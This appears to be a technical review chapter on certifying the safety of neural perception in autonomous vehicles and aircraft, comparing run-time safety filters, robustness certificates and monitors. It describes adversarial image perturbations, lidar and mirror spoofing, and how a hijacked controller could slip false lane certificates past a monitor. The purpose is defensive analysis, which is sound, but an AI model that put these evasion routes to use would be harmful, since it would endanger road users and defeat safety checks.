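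In the model that Rober and colleagues use, the aircraft can steer by at most 12 degrees. If it points 20 degrees outwards, it moves about 1.5 metres further from the centreline before it can turn parallel. Ignoring disturbances, V at this heading is therefore about 0.5 at 8 metres from the centreline and about −0.5 at 9 metres, although c is positive at both distances.

An ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi filter accepts an action if V remains at least 0 after the next step under the worst disturbance. To check this, it needs the true state x. Lin and colleagues point out that the controller in the standard game also receives the true state, and that dropping this assumption would change the structure of the game. Their method avoids the problem by analysing a fixed controller before deployment. Rober and colleagues object that this requires a simplified model of the whole loop, which is hard to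 obtain for a complicated system.

GUARDIAN keeps the standard value function, which a computer can calculate in advance, and brings in the uncertainty only at run time. It scores an action by the worst case over the whole set:

Φ(X̄, u) = min V(f(s, u, d)) over all s in X̄ and all disturbances d.

The filter accepts the planned action if Φ is at least 0. The drawback of this shortcut is that V(s) assumes a controller that can choose the best action for s, but different states in X̄ may call for different actions, and the filter can apply only one.

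### The theorem and its two assumptions

If the aircraft starts in Ω* and two assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees that the filter keeps it in Ω* at every later step. This guarantee has no time limit, unlike that of the run-time method Wang and colleagues proposed in 2021.

Assumption 1 requires that, near the edge of Ω*, the value function V is smooth and any convex set of states has a common safe direction. On the left side of the runway, for instance, steering further right must never lower the value for any state in the set.

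Assumption 2 limits the size of X̄. Whenever the filter overrides the controller, all the states in X̄ that a wrong action could push out of Ω* must lie near the same part of its edge, so that they share a safe direction. If X̄ stretched from one edge of the runway to the other, some states would require a right turn and others a left turn, so no single command would be safe for all of them.

The proof shows that if the true state is in Ω* at one step, it is still in Ω* at the next. If the planned action passes the test, or fails but the substitute passes, the action taken is safe for every state in X̄, including the true one. If no action passes, some steering angle would still keep the true state in Ω*, because it is there now, but the filter cannot determine which angle. If the common safe direction is to the right, the filter steers as far right as possible, which is at least as far right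 as that unknown angle. By Assumption 1, the true state's next value is then at least as high as it would have been with the unknown angle, so it is at least 0.

This explains how the aircraft can be safe when part of X̄ is off the runway. Suppose X̄ runs from 8.5 to 10.5 metres left of the centreline and the aircraft is at 9 metres, where the earlier steps have kept it in Ω*. No steering angle can make the state at 10.5 metres safe, so Φ is negative for every action. The filter only has to keep the true state safe, however, and a full right turn is the best action for every state in X̄, including the true one.

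Engineers can check Assumption 1 before deployment, but the system must check Assumption 2 during operation because the size of X̄ depends on how much perturbations of the latest image can change the network's output. If the check fails, the theorem gives no guarantee for the next step, and the system would need a fallback, such as stopping the aircraft.

A runway suits these assumptions well because its two edges are far apart. An obstacle straight ahead would be harder, because an aircraft slightly to one side of the obstacle's centre should pass on that side. If X̄ contained positions on both sides, no single direction would be safe for all of them, however small X̄ was.

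The theorem also assumes exact values for V and Φ, but the software calculates V on a grid and chooses the substitute action by numerical search, so both may have small errors.

### The attacked aircraft

In their main experiment, Rober and colleagues used the runway task, perception network and control law of Katz and colleagues, with 8 × 16 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11. The attacker had full access to the network and used projected gradient descent to push its estimates towards a chosen false state, with a perturbation bound of ε = 0.021. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this bound is about 5/255, more than twice the perturbation in the car-following study.

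Starting from the same state, the attacked aircraft left the runway without a filter but stayed on it with GUARDIAN. Between 233 and 236 metres along the runway, X̄ extended beyond the edge, and the filter commanded a full 12-degree turn to the right, as in the last case of the proof.

Rober and colleagues also sampled 100,000 trajectories. Each started at a random state in the first X̄ and followed the steering commands from the filtered run, with random disturbances. If a sample left the current X̄, the test moved it back inside, because a state outside X̄ is incompatible with the received image. All the samples stayed safe. They cover many places where the aircraft might have been, but only one sequence of attacked images, so they provide little evidence about other attacks, for which the safety claim rests on the theorem.

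A control step took 0.032 seconds on average on a desktop processor, well within the 0.1 seconds available, but the images have only 128 pixels. The running time of the verifier, CROWN, grows polynomially with the number of layers and neurons. With a larger network, CROWN's bounds could make X̄ too wide to satisfy Assumption 2 even if the computation finished in time.

GUARDIAN builds each X̄ from the current image alone. It could make the set smaller, without losing the true state, by removing every state the aircraft could not have reached from the previous X̄.

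### Why the position of landmarks matters

A second experiment shows the benefit of measuring the network's sensitivity at every step. A simulated vehicle moves within a 10 × 10 metre square and measures its distance to four landmarks. A network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons estimates its position and velocity from the last three sets of measurements. The attacker can change each measured distance by up to 0.05 and tries to make the vehicle appear closer to the centre than it is, so that the controller steers it outwards.

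The effect of such an attack depends on the direction in which the vehicle moves relative to the landmarks. Suppose a landmark is 10 metres away. If the vehicle moves 1 metre directly towards it, the distance falls by 1 metre. If the vehicle moves 1 metre sideways, the distance rises to √101, or about 10.05 metres, and an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can hide the whole movement. Another landmark would reveal the movement only if it were off the line through the vehicle and the first landmark.

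Rober and colleagues compared a square arrangement of landmarks with a triangular one that has most of them along one diagonal. The attack caused larger errors with the triangle, and the verifier's sets were larger in the same areas, so GUARDIAN kept the vehicle further from the boundary there. With each arrangement, GUARDIAN kept all 20 sample trajectories safe, while an ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi filter, which treats the estimate as exact, did not. Each step took only 0.0042 seconds because the network is smaller than the one used for the runway.

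### The rival: control barrier functions

Many safety filters use a control barrier function instead of a value function. The designer chooses a function h that is at least 0 in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter then permits an action only if

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system may approach the boundary, but only ever more slowly, and at the boundary h may not fall any further. Among the permitted actions, the filter picks the one closest to what the controller planned.

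For example, suppose a vehicle that directly controls its speed is d metres from a stop line, with h = d and α(h) = 0.5h. The rule limits its speed to 0.5d metres per second, which is 5 m/s at 10 metres and 1 m/s at 2 metres. If its sensor overestimates the distance by 1 metre, the rule still permits 0.5 m/s at the line, and the vehicle crosses it.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin that depends on a known error bound. In the example, an error of up to 1 metre changes the limit to 0.5(d̂ − 1), and the vehicle stops in time. For more complicated systems, the margin also grows with the strength of the action, because its effect can depend on the state. If the error is too large to determine whether steering right would raise or lower h, there may be no action that satisfies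 the condition. Dean and colleagues describe a relaxed version that always has a solution but no longer guarantees safety.

They tested the method on a simulated Segway, using a learned model to estimate its position and tilt from camera images. With a filter designed for errors of up to 0.2, the Segway stayed in its safe set, while a standard barrier filter let it leave. The largest error in the successful run was 0.201, so strictly speaking the theorem did not cover that run. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues later demonstrated an extended method on a real Segway with a stereo camera in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021).

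*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) presents robust control barrier functions that can be designed without an error bound. They add a margin that depends on how strongly the control affects h. In the stop-line example this margin is a constant, say 0.5 m/s, so the speed limit becomes 0.5d̂ − 0.5. The vehicle then stops at or before the line if the sensor overestimates the distance by up to 1 metre. If the sensor overestimates by 2 metres, the vehicle stops 1 metre past the line, and whether that is acceptable depends on what is there. In general, the system stays within the original safe set when errors are small, and within an enlarged set when they are larger, up to some maximum.

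A fixed margin makes the vehicle cautious even when its estimates are good. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) therefore adjusts the margin during operation. The method samples states around the current estimate, measures how much the control command varies among them, and chooses the settings that enlarge the safe set least. The adjustment is approximate because the samples may miss the worst state.

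### The comparison in one dimension

Rober and colleagues compared all four filters on a system with a single position x, which must stay between −1 and 1. The controller's target is −0.95 for six seconds and then 0.95. The sensor is far more vulnerable near the lower limit. At ε = 0.1, its formula implies that the true position is between 0.93 and 0.97 when the estimate is 0.95, but anywhere from −1.35 to −0.56 when the estimate is −0.95. The attack is a constant shift that always puts the true position at the bottom of this range.

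| Filter | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARDIAN | Safe, cautious mainly near the lower limit | Safe, more cautious than before |
| Measurement-robust barrier | Safe, more cautious than GUARDIAN | No permitted action at some steps |
| Robust barrier | Safe, equally cautious at both limits | Leaves the original safe set |
| Adaptive robust barrier | Crosses the lower limit | Leaves the original safe set |

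GUARDIAN let the estimate reach 0.95 near the upper limit. At the lower limit, the sensor formula implies that it had to intervene at an estimate of about −0.6, because the true position could already be −1. Without an attack, this early intervention would still keep the system at −0.6 when the controller's target is −0.95.

Within 0.9899 of the centre, no action can push the system past a limit in one step, so the theorem's guarantee holds except when X̄ extends beyond 0.9899 on both sides at once. With this sensor, that would require an ε of about 0.75, nearly four times the largest value tested.

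The comparison favours GUARDIAN in some ways. The system has one dimension and one input, so its value function is trivial to compute, and the sensor has a known formula instead of a neural network. The barrier methods were not designed for adversarial attacks. But the measurement-robust filter used the same error bounds as GUARDIAN, so its greater caution and its failure at ε = 0.2 come from the barrier condition, not from poorer information. A barrier filter can also use the verifier's bounds, so the two halves of GUARDIAN are separable.

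### What barrier functions do better

The main advantage of barrier functions is that they don't need a grid over the state space. The computation needed to find V on such a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that this restricts the grid method to systems with few state variables. The landmark vehicle has four state variables, but Rober and colleagues treated its two directions of movement as separate systems, each with a position and a speed, so two small grids are enough. A car whose steering and braking affect each other is harder to separate this way.

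Splitting the vehicle also gave each part a single input, as GUARDIAN's theorem requires. A single input has only two directions, so a direction that is safe for every state in X̄ always leads to one of the two extreme commands. If a vehicle can both steer and brake, the states in X̄ may need different combinations of steering and braking, and the proof no longer works. Rober and colleagues say the filter may still work in practice with several inputs.

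GUARDIAN has so far been tested only in simulation, but Daş and colleagues have run their filter on a real tracked robot with two inputs, speed and turning rate. Each step took about 13 milliseconds, within the 20 available. The filter kept the robot within its limits on a raised platform, but when the robust margin was removed, the robot drove off the edge and tipped over. Another version of the filter, whose margin did not respond to changes in the estimation error, was safe in simulation but failed to keep the real robot within its limits.

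Robust barrier functions also tolerate a wrong error bound better than measurement-robust ones. Nanayakkara and colleagues started a one-dimensional system slightly outside its safe set and increased the estimation error. Beyond a certain error, the measurement-robust filter let the state grow without limit, while the robust filter kept it in a bounded region. GUARDIAN's theorem does not cover the case where X̄ does not contain the true state.

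However, Lin and colleagues describe finding a suitable h as a key difficulty. Nanayakkara and colleagues prove that a robust barrier function exists whenever an ordinary one does, but only if the control inputs are unlimited. An aircraft that can steer by at most 12 degrees does not meet that condition. The value function, by contrast, includes the steering limit from the start.

A neural network could approximate V for systems with too many variables for a grid, and Rober and colleagues plan to try this. But *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) warns that the safe region of a learned value function may contain unsafe states, or states from which no control can keep the system inside the region. A filter that relied on a learned value function would therefore need a second verified network.

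Two more recent methods use value functions together with statistical descriptions of the estimation error. *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) combines a value function with a barrier condition and guarantees safety with a chosen probability over a limited time. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) includes the estimate and its uncertainty in the game, which Lin and colleagues left for future work. GUARDIAN instead calculates the attacker's share of the error from the network's weights and the received image.

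## Camera and lidar fusion, and keypoint detection: certificates for changes other than pixel noise

The filter for the taxiing aircraft protects against an attacker who alters the image data directly and changes each pixel by at most a small amount ε. Most other attackers have to change the scene or the light that reaches the sensor. In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024) argue that a small bound on each pixel does not describe even ordinary disturbances, because it treats the pixels as independent, while a change of lighting or a blurred lens alters many of them together.

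Raising ε does not solve this, because a proof would then also have to cover many changes that neither a shift in lighting nor a blurred lens could cause.

### Attacks that a small bound leaves out

Suppose a sticker covers 10 × 10 pixels of a colour image and changes each colour value by half its range. This perturbation is 0.5 in the ∞-norm, about 64 times the 2/255 in the car-following study. In the 2-norm it is √(300 × 0.25), or about 8.7, while the largest radius certified in the tyre-grip study was about 2.

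Stickers that fool a neural network don't always work against a commercial car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks that hide traffic signs on four commercial vehicle models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle, 28 had no effect, although some sign-recognition functions failed every time. One likely reason is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. A hiding attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once. If there are 20 such moments and they are independent, an attack that hides the sign with 90% probability at each moment has only a 12% chance of hiding it throughout, while one that creates a false sign with 10% probability at each moment has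 an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attacks on lidar can be larger still. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that using lasers to overwrite a lidar's measurements caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in three popular localisation algorithms. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to city streets and indoor spaces, where earlier versions had failed because there were many distinctive features. They also found that comparing the lidar's data with the vehicle's inertial sensor data detects the attack and limits the drift. An attacker may not need electronics. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), ordinary mirrors created phantom obstacles or hid real ones and caused hazardous behaviour in the driving software Autoware. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, traces how such errors can pass through sensor fusion and planning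 and end in a collision.

A norm bound is poorly suited to these attacks. Lidar data are a point cloud, a list of positions in space, and a false point can be tens of metres from the one it replaces. If the attack adds or removes points, the original and altered lists have different lengths, so we cannot simply subtract one from the other to measure the change. An offset bound on the estimated position would still make sense, but a car that had to allow for a 4.2-metre error could not keep to its lane.

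Spoofing satellite navigation falsifies the position directly, so a bound on pixel changes does not cover it. A bound on the position offset helps only if something limits how far the false position can be from the true one. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri reviewed 237 papers in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* and count spoofing among the well-studied attacks with relatively mature defences.

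### One angle instead of thousands of pixels

Huang, Chu and colleagues, in *COMMIT* (2025), describe the permitted changes by a physical quantity. Their system detects the car ahead from a camera image x and a lidar point cloud p. The adversary can turn that car by an angle z, or place it z metres away, which changes both inputs at once. The set of permitted inputs is

{(Tₓ(x, z), Tₚ(p, z)) : z in a given range},

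where Tₓ and Tₚ produce the image and the point cloud for each value of z. Turning the car by 30 degrees may change thousands of pixel values by large amounts, but all the permitted inputs lie on a single curve, because only z varies.

The method covers this curve with small norm bounds. For rotation, it divides the range from −30 to 30 degrees into 600 intervals of 0.1 degrees, and for shifting it divides the range from 10 to 15 metres into 500 intervals of one centimetre. At one end of each interval, it runs the detector on 1,000 copies of the image and point cloud with random noise added. The deployed detector returns the median over such noisy copies, as in the tyre-grip study. Within the interval, this median cannot fall below the percentile

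q = Φ(−√(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²))

of the outputs at the sampled end. Here Mₓ and Mₚ are the largest distances, in the 2-norm, that the image and the point cloud can move within an interval, and σₓ and σₚ are the two noise levels. Pixel values and positions have different scales, so the formula allows a different noise level for each sensor.

For example, suppose both noise levels are 0.25, Mₓ is 0.15 and Mₚ is 0.2. The square root is then √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, and q is about 16%. If 84% of the noisy copies at the sampled angle give a confidence above 0.8, the median confidence is above 0.8 throughout the interval. The smallest bound over all the intervals holds for the whole range.

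To calculate Mₓ and Mₚ, Huang and colleagues assume that no two inputs within an interval differ by more than the two at its ends. A reflection that appears briefly halfway through a turn would violate this assumption. In their 2024 preprint, they say that the assumption is hard to prove, and check it on sampled images instead. For rotation, however, they checked intervals of 0.06 degrees, narrower than the 0.1 degrees used for the certificates. The published check also covers only images, not point clouds.

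Like the tyre-grip certificates, this one is probabilistic, with a stated confidence of 95%. The printed algorithm divides the remaining 5% among the intervals, but not further among the seven numbers that describe a detected box, so the formal confidence in a statement about the whole box is lower than 95%.

### What COMMIT bounds, and for which detectors

Huang and colleagues certify that the detector reports the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, and that the three-dimensional box it draws around the car has an overlap of at least 0.5 with the true box. Overlap is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. The method bounds the box's position, size and angle separately, then divides the smallest possible shared volume by the largest possible combined volume. Both properties compare the output with the truth, so within the certified scene they need no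 separate bound on the clean error.

The tests used 62 scenes for each kind of change, all from one town in the driving simulator CARLA. The images were 64 × 87 pixels. The scenes differed in location, car colour, and whether they included buildings or pedestrians. Each detector found the car in every scene before the attack. The attack tried thousands of angles or distances and kept the worst.

Each pair in the table gives the percentage of scenes in which the undefended detector withstood the attack, then the percentage certified for the smoothed detector. Both percentages are for the full ranges of 30 degrees either way and 10 to 15 metres.

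| Detector | Sensors | Rotation: detected | Rotation: overlap | Shift: detected | Shift: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 32.3 / 75.8 | 0 / 0 | 27.4 / 27.4 | 1.6 / 0 |
| SECOND | Lidar | 1.6 / 0 | 51.6 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 80.6 / 0 |
| CLOCs | Both | 3.2 / 50.0 | 80.6 / 53.2 | 64.5 / 61.3 | 80.6 / 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | Both | 98.4 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| MVX-Net | Both | 3.2 / 99.7 | 75.8 / 0 | 21.0 / 85.5 | 96.8 / 0 |

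One figure must be wrong. MVX-Net's certified 99.7% is a lower bound, so it cannot be higher than the 93.5% that the smoothed version achieved under an actual attack. Also, no whole number of scenes out of 62 gives 99.7%.

Only CLOCs has a certified overlap over the full ranges, so using two sensors does not guarantee robustness. FocalsConv always detected the turned car but put its box in the wrong place. A certified value of zero can also mean that the bound is loose. For example, the smoothed MVX-Net kept sufficient overlap in every scene under attack, but the method could not certify any of them.

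Smoothing can also make detection worse. Under attack with rotations of up to 20 degrees, the undefended CLOCs detected the car in all scenes, while the smoothed version detected it in only half. Huang and colleagues also report certified detection and certified overlap separately. For CLOCs under the full rotation, 31 of the 62 scenes have certified detection and 33 have certified overlap, so as few as two scenes might have both.

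### Why separate limits on keypoints are too strict

A detector can also locate an object through keypoints, which are fixed places on it such as an aircraft's nose and wingtips. For each keypoint, the network produces a grid of scores called a heatmap, and the highest score marks the keypoint's location in the image. A second algorithm then finds the pose (the object's position and orientation) that best fits all the keypoints.

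The 2024 method of Luo and colleagues starts from the largest acceptable error in the pose. It approximates the pose algorithm by a linear function, which turns this requirement into a set of linear inequalities on the keypoint errors. Verification tools at the time could not check conditions that link several keypoints, so the method looks for a separate limit for each keypoint. These limits must be small enough that the pose is acceptable even if every keypoint reaches its limit in the worst direction.

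An illustration with invented numbers shows what this loses. A camera looks down on an aircraft whose nose and tail are 40 pixels apart, and each pixel corresponds to half a metre. Let e₁ and e₂ be the sideways errors of the nose and tail, in pixels. The estimated position is wrong by the average of the two, and the estimated heading by about (e₁ − e₂)/40 radians. If the position must be within 1 metre and the heading within 0.1 radians, the joint conditions are

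|e₁ + e₂| ≤ 4 and |e₁ − e₂| ≤ 4.

Suppose one shadow causes the errors (3, 1) and another causes (1, 3). Both satisfy the conditions, each with a position error of exactly 1 metre. To allow both shadows, separate limits would have to be at least 3 for each keypoint. But those limits would also allow (3, 3), which gives a position error of 1.5 metres. So no pair of separate limits can certify the network against these two shadows, even though neither causes an unacceptable pose.

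The loss grows when limits must be whole pixels. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) gives an example with two keypoints in a 3 × 3 image, where the four coordinate errors must sum to between −1 and 1. Separate limits can let only one coordinate move by a pixel, so they permit three combinations of errors, while the joint condition permits 30.

### Searching for a forbidden combination

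Luo and Liu check the joint condition directly. Their permitted images are all the mixtures of an original image X₀ and a few altered versions of it:

X = ω₀X₀ + ω₁X₁ + … + ωₙXₙ, with every ωᵢ ≥ 0 and a sum of 1.

As with COMMIT's angle, a few numbers describe the whole set. If X₁ is a slightly brighter version and X₂ a slightly darker one, the mixtures cover every brightness in between. But if X₁ adds a person beside the aircraft, the mixtures include that person at every degree of transparency, but not standing a metre further left.

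A verifier first computes a set that contains every heatmap the network could produce from these images. The set has the form

Z = C + c₁G₁ + … + cₘGₘ, with every cₖ between −1 and 1,

where C and the Gₖ are fixed arrays that cover all the heatmaps. The same coefficients cₖ apply to every keypoint, so the set keeps track of which errors can occur together.

A mixed-integer linear program then searches this set for a counterexample. It chooses a pixel for each keypoint and must satisfy two requirements:

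1. The chosen pixels break at least one of the joint inequalities.
2. In each heatmap, the chosen pixel scores at least as high as every pixel that the inequalities could allow for that keypoint.

If no solution exists, no permitted image can lead to a forbidden combination of keypoints. If one exists, the result is "unknown", because the set Z may include heatmaps that the network never produces. The method is therefore sound but incomplete.

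Choosing among all the pixels would take about 94,000 yes-or-no variables, but most pixels can never have the highest score, and the method removes those first. With four altered images and the widest tolerance, this left about 50 variables on average when the added objects stood beside the aircraft, and about 800 when they covered part of it.

### A parked aircraft with 23 keypoints

Luo and Liu tested the method on overhead images of a parked aircraft, using a network with about 657,000 parameters and an input of 64 × 64 pixels. They started from 200 images and added objects found at airports, such as people and vehicles. The table shows the percentage of images certified when each image had one altered version. "Tested" is the percentage for which 100 random mixtures all gave acceptable keypoints. No sound method could certify a higher percentage, and the true limit may be lower because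 some untested mixtures may fail.

| Pose tolerance | Beside: tested | Beside: joint | Beside: separate | Overlapping: tested | Overlapping: joint | Overlapping: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10°; 4, 4 and 20 m | 100 | 99.5 | 47.5 | 100 | 95.4 | 50.0 |
| 5°; 2, 2 and 10 m | 100 | 99.0 | 0 | 100 | 93.3 | 0 |
| 2°; 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 100 | 71.6 | 0 | 96.3 | 64.2 | 0 |
| 1°; 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 88.7 | 10.3 | 0 | 76.3 | 6.2 | 0 |

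Separate limits fail completely once the tolerance is halved. The joint method works at much tighter tolerances, but at the strictest one it certifies few of the images that pass the test. Luo and Liu attribute this gap to the set Z being too large. The gap grows with more altered versions. With four versions that overlap the aircraft, the joint method certified only 51.6% of images at the widest tolerance, although every image still passed the test. The average time per image at that tolerance rose from 40 seconds to 231.

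The percentages leave out images on which the network was too inaccurate before any alteration. At the strictest tolerance, this excluded 103 of the 200 images. The joint method therefore certified 10 of the original 200, which is 10.3% of the 97 that remained.

The experiments with brightness and contrast gave similar rates, but the changes were tiny. The brightness varied by at most two steps out of 255, so a pixel bound of 2/255 would have covered all of these images. The experiments show that the method can handle this kind of change, but they don't show that the network would withstand larger changes in lighting, such as those caused by a passing cloud.

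The soundness theorem also does not cover the step from keypoints to pose, which relies on the linear approximation. That approximation is less accurate for large errors, so a certificate at the widest tolerance does not strictly prove that the position is within 4 metres. Luo and colleagues had used a scaling factor to tighten the limits and reduce this risk, but the factor is a setting, not a proven bound on the approximation error.

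### From a located object to a safe vehicle

A proof about a moving car needs a bound on the error in distance, and COMMIT certifies an overlap. One can convert between them when the car ahead faces straight forward, as in the shifting test. Let that car be L metres long and suppose the predicted box begins a metres beyond its true rear end. The two boxes can then share at most a fraction (L − a)/L of the true box's volume. The overlap cannot exceed this fraction, so a certified overlap of v implies

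a ≤ (1 − v)L.

With an overlap of 0.5, a detector could overestimate the distance to a 4.5-metre-long car by up to 2.25 metres, slightly more than the 2 metres the repaired braking rule allowed in the earlier example. An overlap of 0.8 would reduce the maximum error to 0.9 metres, but COMMIT certified no detector at that level in any scene.

Even if the error bound were small enough, it would apply only to the scene used to compute it, as with any local certificate. In the shifting test, the car ahead moves while the camera stays still, but on a road the camera moves too and the whole background changes.

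The keypoint method has the same difficulty, but more severely. Luo and colleagues state that mixtures of images do not represent changes in the camera's viewpoint or movement of the object, but a vehicle approaching the parked aircraft would cause such changes. The vehicle's controller would also have to be safe for every pose error within the tolerance, but neither keypoint study includes a controller.

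Both certificates also leave out most of the physical attacks described above. An attacker can put a sticker with any pattern on the car ahead, while COMMIT varies only the car's angle or distance. The keypoint method could include an image of a particular sticker among its altered images, but it could not cover every sticker that someone might print.

None of these authors claims to have proved a vehicle safe. Huang and colleagues call their work a step towards certifiably robust autonomous vehicles, and their guarantees cover only the detector. Luo and Liu claim robustness only for the detected keypoints. They plan to tighten the computed sets and extend the method to larger networks.

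## Monitors and statistical error bounds: guarantees that do not analyse the network

The lane-finding network in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, has about 26 convolutional and 7 fully connected layers. Verifying a network of that size is hard, and changes to the scene are harder to describe than pixel noise. In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues therefore leave the network unverified and instead require evidence that each action is safe.

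### Evidence for a small monitor

In their design, the main controller contains all the perception and planning software. Before each action it must send a certificate to a separate monitor. The certificate contains the proposed action, sensor readings that support it and, if necessary, an interpretation of those readings, such as the position of the lane lines. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which readings to submit but can't alter or invent any. If the monitor rejects the certificate, it blocks the action or substitutes a safer one. Safety then depends only on the sensors, the monitor, and the low-level control of the brakes and steering.

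Chow and colleagues argue that a monitor with its own simple perception could not be small enough to verify, prevent collisions and avoid needless braking all at once. For example, a monitor that brakes when at least 10% of the lidar points ahead are close would miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer points, but a much lower threshold would make it brake for snow. Software that filters out snow would be too complicated to verify. In Certified Control, the main controller does the filtering, and the monitor checks only the remaining points.

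To drive straight ahead, the controller submits a certificate consisting of lidar points that lie beyond the car's stopping distance. Each point is evidence that a laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. The monitor checks that the points span the lane and the height of a vehicle, that every scan row within the lane contributes points, and that no horizontal gap is too wide. With one setting, an accepted certificate rules out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 metres, or 90 cm wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 mph, which is enough to rule out a car there but not a motorcycle. A stricter setting would need more points and more checking time.

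The monitor checks lane lines with a geometric test and an image test. Seen from above, the proposed lines must be parallel and the right distance apart (12 feet on a US freeway). The monitor then filters the signed camera image for edges and bright areas, and checks that the best match for each line lies where the controller placed it. An extended version also requires lidar points on the lines, to confirm that the lines are on the ground.

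Chow and colleagues tested the design on a 1/10-scale car. The monitor accepted a certificate when confetti, standing in for snow, fell in front of the car. When they made the controller mistake thin cables for snow and filter them out, the monitor rejected the certificate because the missing points left a gap. Misplaced tape caused the lane finder to report wrong lanes, and the monitor rejected all of them. A Tesla had apparently mistaken a bright reflection on a concrete barrier for a lane line. To imitate this, they raised the tape for one line onto a platform. The lines looked plausible in the camera image, but the lidar check rejected them.

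On recorded drives, the monitor caught several of openpilot's lane errors. It also rejected certificates when the lane markings were faded or hidden by other cars. The lane check took 0.18 seconds per image, which Chow and colleagues consider too slow for a production car. The lidar monitor has 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the software that prepares its certificates.

### Which attacks the monitor would stop

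These experiments staged difficult road conditions, not attacks on a sensor. The table shows what would follow from the design if someone attacked it.

| Attack | What reaches the monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changing data after the sensor signs it | Data that do not match the signature | Rejected |
| Fooling the perception network | A wrong conclusion that the signed data do not support | Rejected if the checks are strict enough |
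| Using a laser to create a false obstacle | Too few distant points in part of the lane | Rejected, so the car stops needlessly |
| Using a laser or a mirror to make an obstacle's points appear distant | False distances with valid signatures | Accepted |
| Painting false lane lines with the correct spacing | Real lines on the real road | Accepted |

Where an attack enters therefore matters more than its size. If malware changes pixels on their way to the network, the monitor still has the signed original for comparison, but if an attacker changes the light entering the camera, the camera signs the altered image. A small change in the light may have little effect on the monitor's edge filters, but the design includes no proof of this.

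A hijacked controller could also exploit the lane check. The monitor compares the camera image with the view from above using a geometric transformation that the controller supplies without a signature. For almost any two straight lines in an image, some transformation makes them parallel and 12 feet apart, so the controller could present a kerb and a crack in the road as a lane. An earlier version of the monitor used a fixed transformation, which would prevent this, but it worked less well on bends and with different camera angles. The controller also determines where the ground is, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that its algorithm for doing so has to be trusted. The signatures must also cover the time of each reading, or the controller could submit an old scan of an empty road.

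### Monitors that look for disagreement

Other monitors compare the outputs of several perception modules. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) did this with Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. Apollo's camera, lidar and radar modules each produce a list of obstacles, and a fourth module fuses the three. Eighteen tests compare these lists in pairs, checking whether both contain the same number of obstacles, whether matching obstacles are within 2.5 metres of each other, and whether both lists assign them to the same class. A failed test shows that at least one of the two lists is wrong, but not which one.

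A system is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify every active failure, provided there are at most κ of them. For Apollo, κ is 5 if a test fails whenever either list is wrong, and 3 if a test may pass when both lists are wrong.

A module that produces a wrong list counts as at least two failures, one for the module and one for its output, so the guarantee covers two faulty modules when κ is 5 but only one when κ is 3. The lower value arises because two of the four lists can contain the same error. Those two then agree with each other and contradict the other two, and the results do not show which pair is right. With the weakest assumptions about the tests, κ is 0.

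An attacker would try to cause this kind of agreement, but it also happened without one in a scenario where a deer crosses the road. The radar detected the deer and the camera missed it, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. But then the deer left the radar's field of view, the camera and lidar modules both missed it, and for a few metres there was no alarm. Certified Control would handle this moment better, because a deer within the stopping distance blocks laser beams whether or not a network recognises it, so the certificate would have a gap.

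Small errors can also go unnoticed. If the lidar is correct, an attack can shift the camera's estimate of an obstacle's position by up to 2.5 metres and the estimate will still pass the position test. That is more than the 2 metres of error that the repaired braking rule allowed for in the earlier example.

### A bound from held-out errors

The braking rule needs a limit on the error in the distance estimate, and conformal prediction derives one from measurements alone. Take N images that played no part in training and whose true distances are known. Run the network on them, compute the errors and sort them from smallest to largest: e₍₁₎ ≤ e₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ e₍N₎. Then choose an acceptable probability α that the next error exceeds the bound. The bound is

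q = e₍k₎, with k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. The guarantee is

P(new error ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

For 99 calibration errors and α = 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.5 metres, a new error exceeds 0.5 metres with a probability of at most 5%. This assumes that all 100 errors come from the same random process, so the new error is equally likely to take any place in their ranking. It can exceed 0.5 metres only if it is one of the five largest of the 100, which has a 5% chance.

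For α = 1%, k is 99, so the bound is the largest calibration error. For α = 0.5%, k would be 100, but there are only 99 errors, so the method gives no finite bound.

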